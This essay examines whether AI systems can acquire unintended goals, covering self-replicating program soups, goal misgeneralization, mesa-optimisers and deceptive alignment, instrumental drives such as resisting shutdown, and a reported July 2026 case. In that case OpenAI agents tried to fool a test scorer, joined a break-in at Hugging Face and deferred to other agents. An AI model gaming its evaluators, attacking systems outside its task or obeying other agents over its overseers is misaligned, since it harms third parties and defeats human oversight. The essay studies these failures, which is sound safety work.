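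Ten sensors have 1,024 combinations of readings, which allow 2^1024 possible behaviours, a number with 309 digits. Again, only one of them matches a given rule, such as ringing when six or more sensors detect smoke. If the owner picked a behaviour at random, the chance of getting the right one would be tiny for the small box and far smaller for the large one.

Even if some mistakes are allowed, only a tiny fraction of the possible larger boxes work. About one in 780,000 possible five-sensor boxes gives the right answer for at least 90% of the combinations, compared with fewer than one in 10^160 ten-sensor boxes.

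Selection changes the odds because it can find the arrangement piece by piece. Somebody who checks one combination at a time and corrects the box whenever it is wrong needs at most 32 corrections for the small box and 1,024 for the large one. Hillis used a less direct kind of selection to evolve programs that sort numbers. He made the better sorters more likely to survive and reproduce, and after tens of thousands of generations he had very efficient programs that he did not understand in detail.

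The calculation can't give the probability that the internet will develop a mind, because real machines are not drawn at random. Engineers choose the parts of a telephone network because they work, and a new combination of working parts is much more likely to do something useful than a random one. Random wiring also tends to favour simple behaviour, such as a network that never rings. Besides, a huge number of different machines might count as having a mind, and nobody knows what proportion of all possible machines they make up. The calculation does show that adding parts multiplies the useless arrangements along with the useful ones, and something has to pick the useful ones out. Turing similarly wrote that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do something senseless.

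A language model has as many weights and connections just before training as it does afterwards, but until it is trained it produces gibberish. Larger models generally learn more than smaller ones, but size only increases how much a model can learn from training.

### Is machine intelligence impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, argue that people can neither design an intelligent machine nor create the conditions for one to evolve. They use a modest standard of intelligence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which even an ant meets. The machine must be able to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to maintain its life and reproduce.

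Their argument contrasts machines with the world around them. An engineer can describe a steam engine with a fixed list of variables. Its motion follows a regular pattern, and it works the same way anywhere. In a school playground, by contrast, new kinds of behaviour appear, patterns change for countless reasons, and everything depends on the surroundings. A mathematical model needs a fixed list of variables, so nobody can write an accurate model of such a system. Training doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because a model that learns from examples needs examples that represent what it will meet later, and past conversations or traffic are never a fair sample of what comes next.

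Landgrebe and Smith drew several testable conclusions. They said that machines could not learn to hold real conversations, and that a trained chatbot would soon show that it could not meet basic human expectations. They noted that more than fifty years after the first chatbots, such programs still could not smoothly book a flight. They also said that a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco would keep encountering situations unlike anything in its training, such as a flock of birds flying low over the road while a child runs after a ball. In their view, trained models did not generalise and would always be restricted to narrow tasks.

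These claims have held up poorly. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and the same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. AI agents can book flights on ordinary websites. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its San Francisco service to the general public in 2024. On Landgrebe and Smith's argument, no amount of training should have made these things possible. They could point out that chatbots still make mistakes no person would make, and that Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has mapped and can get advice from remote staff, but these are limits on how well the machines perform.

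The argument probably goes wrong in assuming that adequate behaviour requires an accurate model. Nobody can predict exactly what a street full of people will do, but a driver doesn't have to, because slowing down is a good response to many different surprises. Ants face the same difficulty as machines, since neither an ant's own past nor its ancestors' past is a fair sample of its future, yet ants cope. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that an ant is a complex system and a computer is not. They would then have to explain how being a complex system helps an ant learn from unrepresentative experience.

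They may still be right by Brooks's standard, since no chatbot keeps itself alive or reproduces as an ant does. But their conclusion that people have no reason to fear a superintelligent machine doesn't follow, because it assumes that a machine must match an insect before it can match a human at anything that matters. Language models already write better computer programs than most people can, though none could do what an ant does in a garden.

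Landgrebe and Smith discuss spontaneous intelligence in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, people could soon do so too. They answer that intelligence arose through an immense series of mostly chance events, from the drive to survive and reproduce that every living organism has. Nobody knows how to engineer that drive or imitate the pressure of evolution. They add that anyone who knew how to emulate evolution would not need to, because intelligent life is less complex than the process that produced it.

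The flaw in this reply to Chalmers is that people can start a process without understanding it. Hillis said he would have had very little idea how to fix his simulation if it had failed, but it produced working programs. People also bred dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The point about the drive to survive is a stronger objection to the critical-mass idea. Telephone exchanges do not make slightly different copies of themselves or last longer by competing with each other for what they need, so connecting more of them does not start the process that gave animals their goals. Computer programs, however, can copy themselves, and researchers can test by experiment whether such a process could begin among them.

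## Can programs that copy themselves arise from random code?

In *The general and logical theory of automata*, a lecture given in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build others as complicated as themselves, or more so. Below that threshold, he argued, a machine can build only simpler things, as a machine tool makes parts less complicated than itself. This limit might seem to apply to all machines, since a machine that builds another has to contain a full description of it as well as the means to carry it out. If it did, each generation would be simpler than the last, and machines could never evolve as animals have.

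According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, von Neumann's design for such a machine has four parts. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller runs these two in turn. The fourth part is a description of the other three. When the machine reproduces, the constructor first builds a new constructor, copier and controller from the description. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine.

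The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would make it endlessly long.

The description can also cover extra parts that do other jobs. If an accident changes that part of the description, the offspring inherit the change and can usually still reproduce. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann wanted machines whose other tasks could become more complex in this way as they evolved. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that he considered mere copying trivial because crystals do it. His threshold therefore marks where evolution towards greater complexity can start, which may be well above the point where copying can start. His design also doesn't explain how the first such machine could arise without a designer.

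### Starting from a hand-written program

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Tom Ray (1991) studied what happens after programs can copy themselves, rather than how copying originates. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra gave each program a short turn on the processor and sometimes changed an instruction at random. When memory was about 80% full, it began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors.

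Within a few million instructions, parasites appeared. Ray's program found its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and another marker showed where its copying routine started. Changing a single bit could turn this marker into the end marker. The altered program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting their neighbours but let them run their neighbours' code, so the short program could still reproduce by using the copying routine of a full-length program nearby.

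Some longer programs then evolved resistance to these parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Ray also found programs that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these programs, the routine did not return control, and from then on the parasite's processor time was used to copy that program instead. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original.

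Ray designed none of these relationships, so his experiment shows that selection among self-copying programs can produce unplanned behaviour. But most of this behaviour helped programs copy themselves faster or exploit other programs, and shorter programs often do this better than longer ones. Selection in Tierra did little to favour other abilities.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), rewarded programs for performing logical functions. They used Avida, a system similar to Tierra, and started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written replicator that could perform none of these functions. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time, by 2 for the easiest functions and by up to 32 for the hardest. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.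 Avida's only logical instruction outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise, and a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, Lenski and colleagues rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, and it never evolved, although these populations produced more variants on average. In one successful population that they studied closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

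In Avida, selection produced a complicated function piece by piece, but only when some of the earlier pieces were useful too. Complicated abilities might evolve among programs in this way, but people wrote Avida's first replicator and chose which abilities to reward.

### Replicators from random bytes

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues removed both the hand-written replicator and the rewards. They filled a "soup" with 2^17 (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each. In BFF, their main programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. The computer skips the other bytes.

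BFF is an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. It has two "heads" that mark positions in a program. Four instructions move a head one place left or right, and two raise or lower the byte under the first head by one. Two more copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and the last two mark the start and end of a loop. Programs and data occupy the same memory, so a running program can rewrite itself.

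In each interaction, the computer picks two programs at random and joins them end to end to make one 128-byte program. It starts at the first byte and carries out any instructions it finds until the program ends or the computer has read 8,192 characters. Then it cuts the result in half and returns both halves, with any changes, to the soup. The procedure doesn't test or reward the programs.

Most early interactions change little. But suppose the first program contains a loop that copies a byte, moves both heads and repeats. If the heads are in suitable positions, the loop writes the first program over the second, leaving two copies in the soup. In one replicator from these experiments, the heads move in opposite directions, so the copy comes out backwards. The copy works just as well because the program is a palindrome.

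To detect when a replicator had taken over, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compressed the soup like a computer file. Random bytes barely compress, but a soup full of copies compresses very well. Their measure, "high-order entropy", is the variety of the individual bytes minus the compressed size per byte. It is near zero for random noise and rises sharply when a replicator takes over. This happened in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interactions.

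The researchers concluded that most replicators arose because programs modified themselves and each other. The computer also mutated 0.024% of the bytes as it went along, but replicators took over about as often in runs without mutation. To check whether the random bytes at the start had included a replicator by luck, the researchers ran 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over just three of them. When they added one hand-written replicator at the start of such short runs, it took over 22% of the time. Even allowing for replicators that died out early, few soups can have started with one.

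Other languages gave different results. With one version of Forth, in which a single instruction can copy itself into the next program, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor that the researchers simulated. Ray had feared that real machine code was too "brittle" for evolution, meaning that almost any change would break a program, but the Z80 result shows that some real machine code can support it.

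No replicators arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers managed to write in it was 60 bytes long. They then devised a variant of the language in which a replicator could be 25 bytes long, but none arose there either. When they put a hand-written replicator into a soup of programs in either language, it often took over, so replicators could spread once one existed.

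Length probably explains much of the difference, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect. A particular sequence of four random bytes comes up once in about 4 billion tries, and a soup of 131,072 programs has millions of places where it could start. A particular sequence of 25 bytes comes up once in about 10^60 tries. Many different sequences might work, so these figures don't give the true odds, but they show how quickly the chance of a replicator forming at random falls as the shortest one gets longer.

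### Finding a replicator and spreading it

A later study by some of the same researchers revises the conclusion about where replicators come from. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes. After five such rounds, it checks whether most of the program has survived. They used a version of the language with only one copying instruction, which also moves the read head automatically.

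In a soup of interacting programs, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, counting both programs again after every interaction. When Knierim and colleagues instead generated programs at random, with all 256 byte values equally likely, it took about 29 million. When they changed the mix so that about half the bytes were instructions, it took 450,000, fewer than in the soup.

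Knierim and colleagues also tried changing about one byte in 200 at a time, because generating whole new programs adds far more randomness than the soup does. With equally likely byte values, finding a replicator this way took about 950 million programs, many more than in the soup. With their best mix of bytes it took 1.9 million, again fewer than in the soup. Interaction helps if the starting mix is poor, but it is not an especially powerful way to search for replicators.

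Interaction matters more once a replicator has appeared, because the replicator can take over only if it can write over other programs. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces into longer ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over. The 2024 study's central finding, that copying can begin without anyone writing a program that copies, still holds. It requires a language in which short programs can copy themselves, enough attempts, and a way for the copies to spread.

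### What replicators evolved to do

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, asked whether programs that started as random bytes could also evolve to solve problems. They divided 524,288 programs, each 32 bytes of Z80 code, into 32 groups. Each group had its own polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic, even though the Z80 has no instruction for multiplication. A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs became more likely to interact with another program, but the computer did not copy it, so only a program that could copy itself could benefit from the extra interactions.

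The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. They overwrote programs that could calculate, so the number of solved problems fell. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes and left room for calculation, so the number of solved problems rose again. The later design also survived mutations better, so it won even when there were no problems to solve, though more slowly.

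Solving the harder polynomials depended on solving easier ones first, as EQU had depended on simpler logic functions in Avida. Groups that never mixed solved nothing beyond linear functions. When 5% of a program's partners came from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy problems spread to other groups and became starting points for quadratics and cubics. But the populations solved more of the hard problems when Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system, which left the programs' bytes free for calculation.

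Some programs also came to behave differently during a test. Cicala and colleagues reduced the advantage of programs that took many steps to calculate their answers, and many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had finished. A minority stopped early only during the test. They could do this because one storage location in the processor held the test input, usually a nonzero number, during tests and always held zero when two programs interacted. A program can therefore distinguish a test from other situations by responding to one number, without understanding what a test is.

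This is about as close as these replicators come to perceiving anything. None of them plans, or represents what would follow from different actions. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction and its closest relatives, the populations with problems to solve eventually evolved another compact way to copy. This happened over many generations, as one kind of program replaced another. No single program changed its method because the old one had failed. A mouse, by contrast, can find another source of food within its lifetime, although from a distance both look like a system finding a new route to its goal.

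Longer programs and richer problems might take evolution further, and no experiment has shown where it would stop. Cicala and colleagues give their 32-byte limit as one reason for the ceiling they found. But a soup of short self-copying programs is an extremely early stage of evolution, and it may be very far from anything like a mouse.

People also supplied much of what the replicators needed. Von Neumann's machine contains its own constructor, but in most soups the surrounding system does much of the construction, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) helps to show. The experimenters chose languages with instructions for copying, ran random bytes as if they were programs, and let programs overwrite each other. Ordinary operating systems prevent most of this. Lenski and colleagues add that computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate unless somebody intervenes.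 These experiments are therefore weak evidence that replicators could arise by accident on the internet. They are even less relevant to AI models that copy themselves between computers, since people designed those models and the software they run on.

The replicators also depended completely on processor time from the host computer. In Avida, "energy" means permission to carry out an instruction. Tierra's programs could take processor time from each other, but they could not get any more from the real computer, where Ray described them as "nothing more than data". Selection could not favor programs that protected the electricity supply, because nothing a program did could affect it. Whoever ran the experiment could end it by stopping one ordinary program.

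### Machines that seek energy and reproduce

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI* (*Organisms*), argues that machines could become dangerous if they got their own energy. He says that intelligence alone does not give anything a reason to act. Living things act because they must capture energy to maintain themselves and reproduce, and bacteria did this long before any creature could think. He warns that people might create "biodigital agents" that do the same, deliberately or by accident, and that these could spread like an invasive species even if they were much less intelligent than people.

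Hossaini is right that a replicator doesn't need intelligence to do harm, but his evidence that machines could become biodigital agents is much weaker. He cites bees that can count by flying past a pattern in a particular way, and a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. These examples show that simple systems can behave flexibly, but the robot did not get its own energy or build another robot. Hossaini says only that it could cause widespread harm if it could produce its own replacements, which is the hardest part, as it was for George Eliot's self-supplying machines. Software can copy itself far more easily, but only on computers that already have power.

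One of Hossaini's own examples also counts against his emphasis on energy. He contrasts bacteria, which process energy, with viruses, which are inert outside a living cell. But he also gives smallpox, a virus, as an example of the harm a mindless replicator can do. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people while relying entirely on their cells for energy. A computer worm likewise runs on electricity that its victims pay for. As with the steam engines in *Erewhon*, this dependence is a weakness only if somebody can cut off the supply without doing too much harm to themselves.

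Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but the standards would cover a solar-powered weather buoy, which can't reproduce, and not a computer worm, which can. A rule against unauthorised copying would address the danger better. He also suggests auditing the energy use of digital systems for signs of unknown agents, though he admits that nobody knows whether any exist. An audit could reveal a replicator that used a lot of processor time but would probably miss one that used very little.

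## Can training give a system goals that nobody wrote into it?

In most of the soups of random bytes, nobody set the programs a test, and they evolved to do little except copy themselves. Training is selection by a test that people have written, and it has produced far more capable systems. People can choose what training rewards, but they have less control over what the finished system pursues, because the test measures only what the system does, not why.

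Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, shows how a system's goals can differ from what people wrote into it. At first the program acts almost at random. When an action leads to a reward, which is only a number that the training software records, the software adjusts the program's weights to make similar actions more likely.

The program doesn't need a description of what the reward is for, and it can keep acting without any reward once training is over. It keeps the weights that produced the rewarded actions. If two sets of weights earn the same score, as the weights for "go to the cheese" and "go north" would for the artificial mouse, the program may end up with the simpler set or the one that training happened to reach first.

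The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, compares training with evolution, which gave animals a liking for pleasure and a dislike of pain because these usually helped them survive and reproduce. But an animal can pursue pleasure even when doing so kills it. In experiments where pressing a lever sends current through a wire into an animal's brain and causes pleasure, the animal soon spends all its time pressing the lever, and eventually dies because it doesn't eat or drink.

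### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mismatch in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits and monsters, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right. Then they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still jumped over pits and monsters skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

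The agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place. If it had failed to cope with those levels, it would have fallen into a pit or got stuck. Running to the end had earned the full reward only because the coin was always there in the original levels. The researchers also trained agents with the coin moved in a share of the levels, up to about a tenth. As that share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often.

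Another of their experiments used a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although it had been rewarded only for opening chests.

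The CoinRun agent is goal-directed in a modest sense, because it reaches the end of levels it has never seen by whatever path the obstacles allow. The experiment doesn't settle whether its goal is to reach the right-hand side, the wall at the end, or the place where coins used to be. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal doesn't have to be entirely inside the agent. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Whether we call its goal "cheese" depends partly on which yellow things are around it.

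Developers can fix this failure by moving the coin, but they have to think of it first. An agent that works in ordinary offices or on the internet will encounter a huge number of features that happened to go together in training, and nobody can separate them all in advance.

### When a trained system does its own searching

The CoinRun agent may have learned only a large set of reactions, such as jumping when there is a pit ahead. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what would happen if training produced a system that itself searched for a good course of action. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through options, such as actions or plans, for those that do well by some standard represented inside it. Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If the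 trained system is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

By this definition, a thing can serve a purpose without being an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. People searched through possible shapes to design it, and that search ended before anyone used the cap. A mesa-optimiser would keep searching after its training ended.

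A mesa-optimiser with the wrong standard could be more dangerous than an agent with the wrong habits. An agent that has only learned reactions tends to become clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings, but a mesa-optimiser can search for and find a plan it never used in training. It will judge that plan by its own standard, even if the developers wanted something else.

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to be more likely when the training tasks are varied. In their model, training can produce a fixed amount of improvement, say 1,000 units. If there are only ten kinds of situation, each can get a ready-made response worth 100 units. Alternatively, 400 units can go into a general planner that adds 10 units in every situation, with the remaining 600 divided among ready-made responses. Each situation then gets 60 + 10 = 70 units, which is less than the 100 it would get without the planner.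 With a hundred kinds of situation, ready-made responses alone give each one only 10 units, while including the planner gives 6 + 10 = 16. With these invented numbers, the planner is better once there are more than forty kinds of situation.

The best amount of search is the value of x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x, where P is the total improvement that training can provide, f(x) is the part of P needed to learn that amount of search, and N is the number of kinds of situation. Only the first term shrinks as N grows.

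The model also has to be large enough to contain a search procedure, and it helps if the model can store intermediate results. Training that favours compact solutions may make search more likely, because a short procedure can replace a long list of responses. Rewarding quick answers should have the opposite effect, since searching takes time.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a system that behaves well in training only to protect a different goal. It would have to care about what happens after the next change to its weights, know that training is selecting it by a particular standard, and expect the threat of being changed to end eventually. A game-playing agent is unlikely to meet these conditions, but a language model might meet them more easily because its training data includes a great deal about how developers train language models.

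The 2019 paper contained no experiments, and its model shows only which way training would push if it could produce searching. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, makes the much stronger claim that agency will very probably arise spontaneously when developers train large modern models. In Kapelko's account, an agent balances curiosity, which leads it to seek situations it predicts badly, against "empowerment", which means having many possible actions with predictable results. Kapelko calculates that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible reward functions (the rules that determine what earns a reward) describe such an agent. But these functions are mathematically smooth, so a neural network should be able to approximate them easily.

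The calculation doesn't support the claim. A network may also be able to approximate the heights of the Alps easily, but it won't learn them unless doing so improves its score. Kapelko would need to show that ordinary training tasks reward the balance of curiosity and empowerment. Kapelko also admits that the paper's definition of an agent has rather weak formal grounds.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

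In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside the network of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so a bad push can leave one stuck in a corner for good.

The agent's designers gave its network memory and several rounds of calculation before each move, which would help it plan. They did not give it the rules of the game or any procedure for searching through moves. It learned by playing and earning rewards.

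Bush and colleagues first looked for signs of a plan in the network's activity. For each square of the grid, they asked which direction the player would next step onto it from, if at all, and which direction the player would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answers from the part of the network that dealt with that square. The probes could often predict what the agent would do many moves later, and did much better than probes given only the picture of the board.

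A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers tested whether changing the plan would change what the agent did. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the pattern that normally meant "go this way" to the network's activity along the long route. In most cases the agent took the long route.

The plan also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent wait a few turns at the start of a level, the probes' readings became more accurate as it waited. The agent seemed to build routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to drop the parts that didn't work. Training had produced something close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by search, though nobody had programmed it.

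The Sokoban agent used its plans to get boxes onto targets, which is what its developers had rewarded. The CoinRun agent had a goal nobody intended, but the experiment gave no evidence that it planned. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that a trained system could plan towards an unintended goal, but neither showed a system doing so.

Finding a plan is also easier than finding out what it is for. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell which task a network had learned from its weights alone, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can do the same job.

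Bush and colleagues had an easier problem, since they studied one network while it played, knew which square each part of it dealt with, and were looking for its next moves rather than its goal. The classifier's failure therefore doesn't cast doubt on their result, but it does suggest that developers can't yet tell what a model is trying to achieve by inspecting its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a similar finding from a study of mice, in which brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task but did not represent any particular goal. They recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations instead.

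### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

If nobody can read a system's goal, it helps to know what systems with very different goals have in common. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) asked what harm could come from a robot whose only goal was to play chess well. He argued that unless people designed it very carefully, it would try to get more computing power, copy itself to other machines and resist being switched off, even without any dislike of people, because all of these would help it play more and better chess.

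In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general. He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily have wise or kind goals. But he argued that many final goals would lead to the same instrumental goals, including self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Someone who didn't know whether a system's final goal was to cure diseases or make paper clips could still predict that it would seek resources such as money.

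Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain how a system can acquire goals that nobody wrote into it. Building a house requires bricks or something like them, although nothing about bricks makes them become a house. An AI system, like a house, has a purpose that people imposed on it. If they reward it for completing long tasks where computing is scarce, getting more computing becomes necessary for that purpose, even if nobody listed it as a goal.

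Fourie adds that some harmful behaviour will arise by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Each had a reason to be there, but neither had planned the meeting. A training method, a user's request and a fault in a computer system may similarly combine to cause harm that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that developers can't remove instrumental goals as they would a bug, and should try to keep them within acceptable limits, for instance by shortening the time over which a system plans.

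That remedy shows that instrumental goals are less inevitable than they seem. A system with ten minutes to sort a list of names has little use for more money. Developers can choose tasks, time limits and surroundings in which grabbing resources doesn't help, which gives the system much less reason to pursue instrumental goals. These restrictions also make the system somewhat less useful, since customers will pay more for an agent that can work on a difficult job for a week.

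### Does consistent choice make a system dangerous?

Some writers have tried to show that any sufficiently capable system will become the kind of agent Omohundro described. Their argument begins with a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If she has an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back, so she ends up where she started but three pennies poorer. A capable system would avoid losing money this way, so its choices should be consistent. Under certain conditions, consistent choices are the same as those of an agent that gives every outcome a score, or utility, and chooses the option with the highest average score. They conclude that such an agent will relentlessly pursue its highest-scoring outcome, and will want resources and self-preservation to reach it.

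Rohin Shah objected to that last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He imagined a robot that only twitches. Its behaviour is perfectly consistent if we suppose that it gives a score of one to the exact history of the world in which it makes those twitches, and zero to every other history. Any behaviour can be made consistent in this way, so we can't conclude from consistency alone that a system will seek power.

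Omohundro's argument also requires the system's goal to concern some lasting result in the world, such as games won or parcels delivered. Shah's objection doesn't show that trained systems will lack such goals. People have good commercial reasons to train systems to achieve results, and the more a reward depends on the result of a long task, the less the system they are building resembles the twitching robot.

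Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenged an earlier step. Suppose someone has job offers in Paris and Rome and can't say that she prefers either. Raising the Paris salary by £100 would not make her prefer that job, because the two jobs are too different to compare so finely. She therefore has no firm preference between the Rome job and the Paris job at either salary, although she prefers the Paris job at the higher salary to the same job at the lower one.

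Somebody might exploit this by getting her to swap the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, and then the Rome job for the worse-paid Paris job. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Her preferences still have gaps, and no single set of scores can represent them. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that a capable agent must behave as though it were maximising a score. This matters for whether a system would try to avoid being switched off, since it might have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time.

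These replies refute the claim that dangerous goals follow from rationality alone. But training could still produce such goals, because they help a system earn rewards. Bengio makes this more modest point when he says that a system given a goal by people has to form its own subgoals to reach it. Researchers have to observe trained systems to find out whether they do this and to what extent.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July 2026

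In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done and why. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

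In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to the test, though she had expected to find them stealing the answers. Each problem required them to obtain a hidden piece of data by a specified route, and the instructions stated that any other route would count as a failure. The test makers estimated that the specified route was impossible in 30 to 40% of the problems. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by another route.

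The agents therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its systems held clues about the scorer. OpenAI had not included the check the agents were worried about, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The short Z80 programs that behaved differently during tests were responding to a single number in the processor. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, read the research paper that described their test, drew a wrong conclusion about how OpenAI would mark it, and spent days acting on that conclusion. This is what we would expect if the agents were trying to get a passing score and thought the scorer read their records, but not if they were trying to solve the problems they were given.

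Many of the agents identified their problems as impossible but kept looking for a way to pass. An agent whose goal was to follow the instructions could have reported this and stopped. The impossible problems resemble the moved coin in CoinRun because they separate two goals that usually go together. When every problem in a test is solvable, solving a problem usually also earns a passing score, so an observer can't easily tell which of the two an agent is pursuing.

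OpenAI's instructions asked for a particular kind of solution and ruled out the others, so it would be misleading to say that the agents simply pursued their assigned goal by unwanted means. The goal of passing was not entirely new, however. Developers commonly reward agents in training for passing automatic tests, so an agent could naturally learn to want to pass, even though no one wrote that into its instructions. Bengio's comparison with companies fits this case. Society wants companies to provide useful things, but gives them the more measurable aim of making a profit within the law, and some of them then lobby to change the law. OpenAI's agents likewise tried to influence the process that judged them.

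The attack on Hugging Face looks like it served an instrumental goal. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier work, hoped that the company's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of a connection, although its record ends soon afterwards. If it had wanted control of Hugging Face as an end in itself, the lack of a connection would have given it no reason to lose interest.

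The agents' help for one another is a better candidate for a new goal. To give the others information, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Some of this help involved little sacrifice, because agents recruiting volunteers looked for ones that had nearly used up their computing allowance, or that believed the scorer would fail them anyway for having already seen the answer. But Cotra says that agents were often eager to help their "peers" even when it did nothing for their own task, and Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent as reasoning "We should obey collective" shortly before it agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

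Training could explain this too. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. If training is the explanation, the agents applied a habit of cooperation, useful in a team, to hundreds of strangers who were cheating. Nobody intended that, but it is closer to running past the coin than to a machine inventing a purpose for itself.

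The discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Most of the others recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. They seem to have understood the rule, but it influenced their actions less than the goals of passing the test and helping the group.

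Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She is comparing the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long they kept going and how hard they tried to deceive the scorer. A commenter on her article thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete a task and found deception useful.

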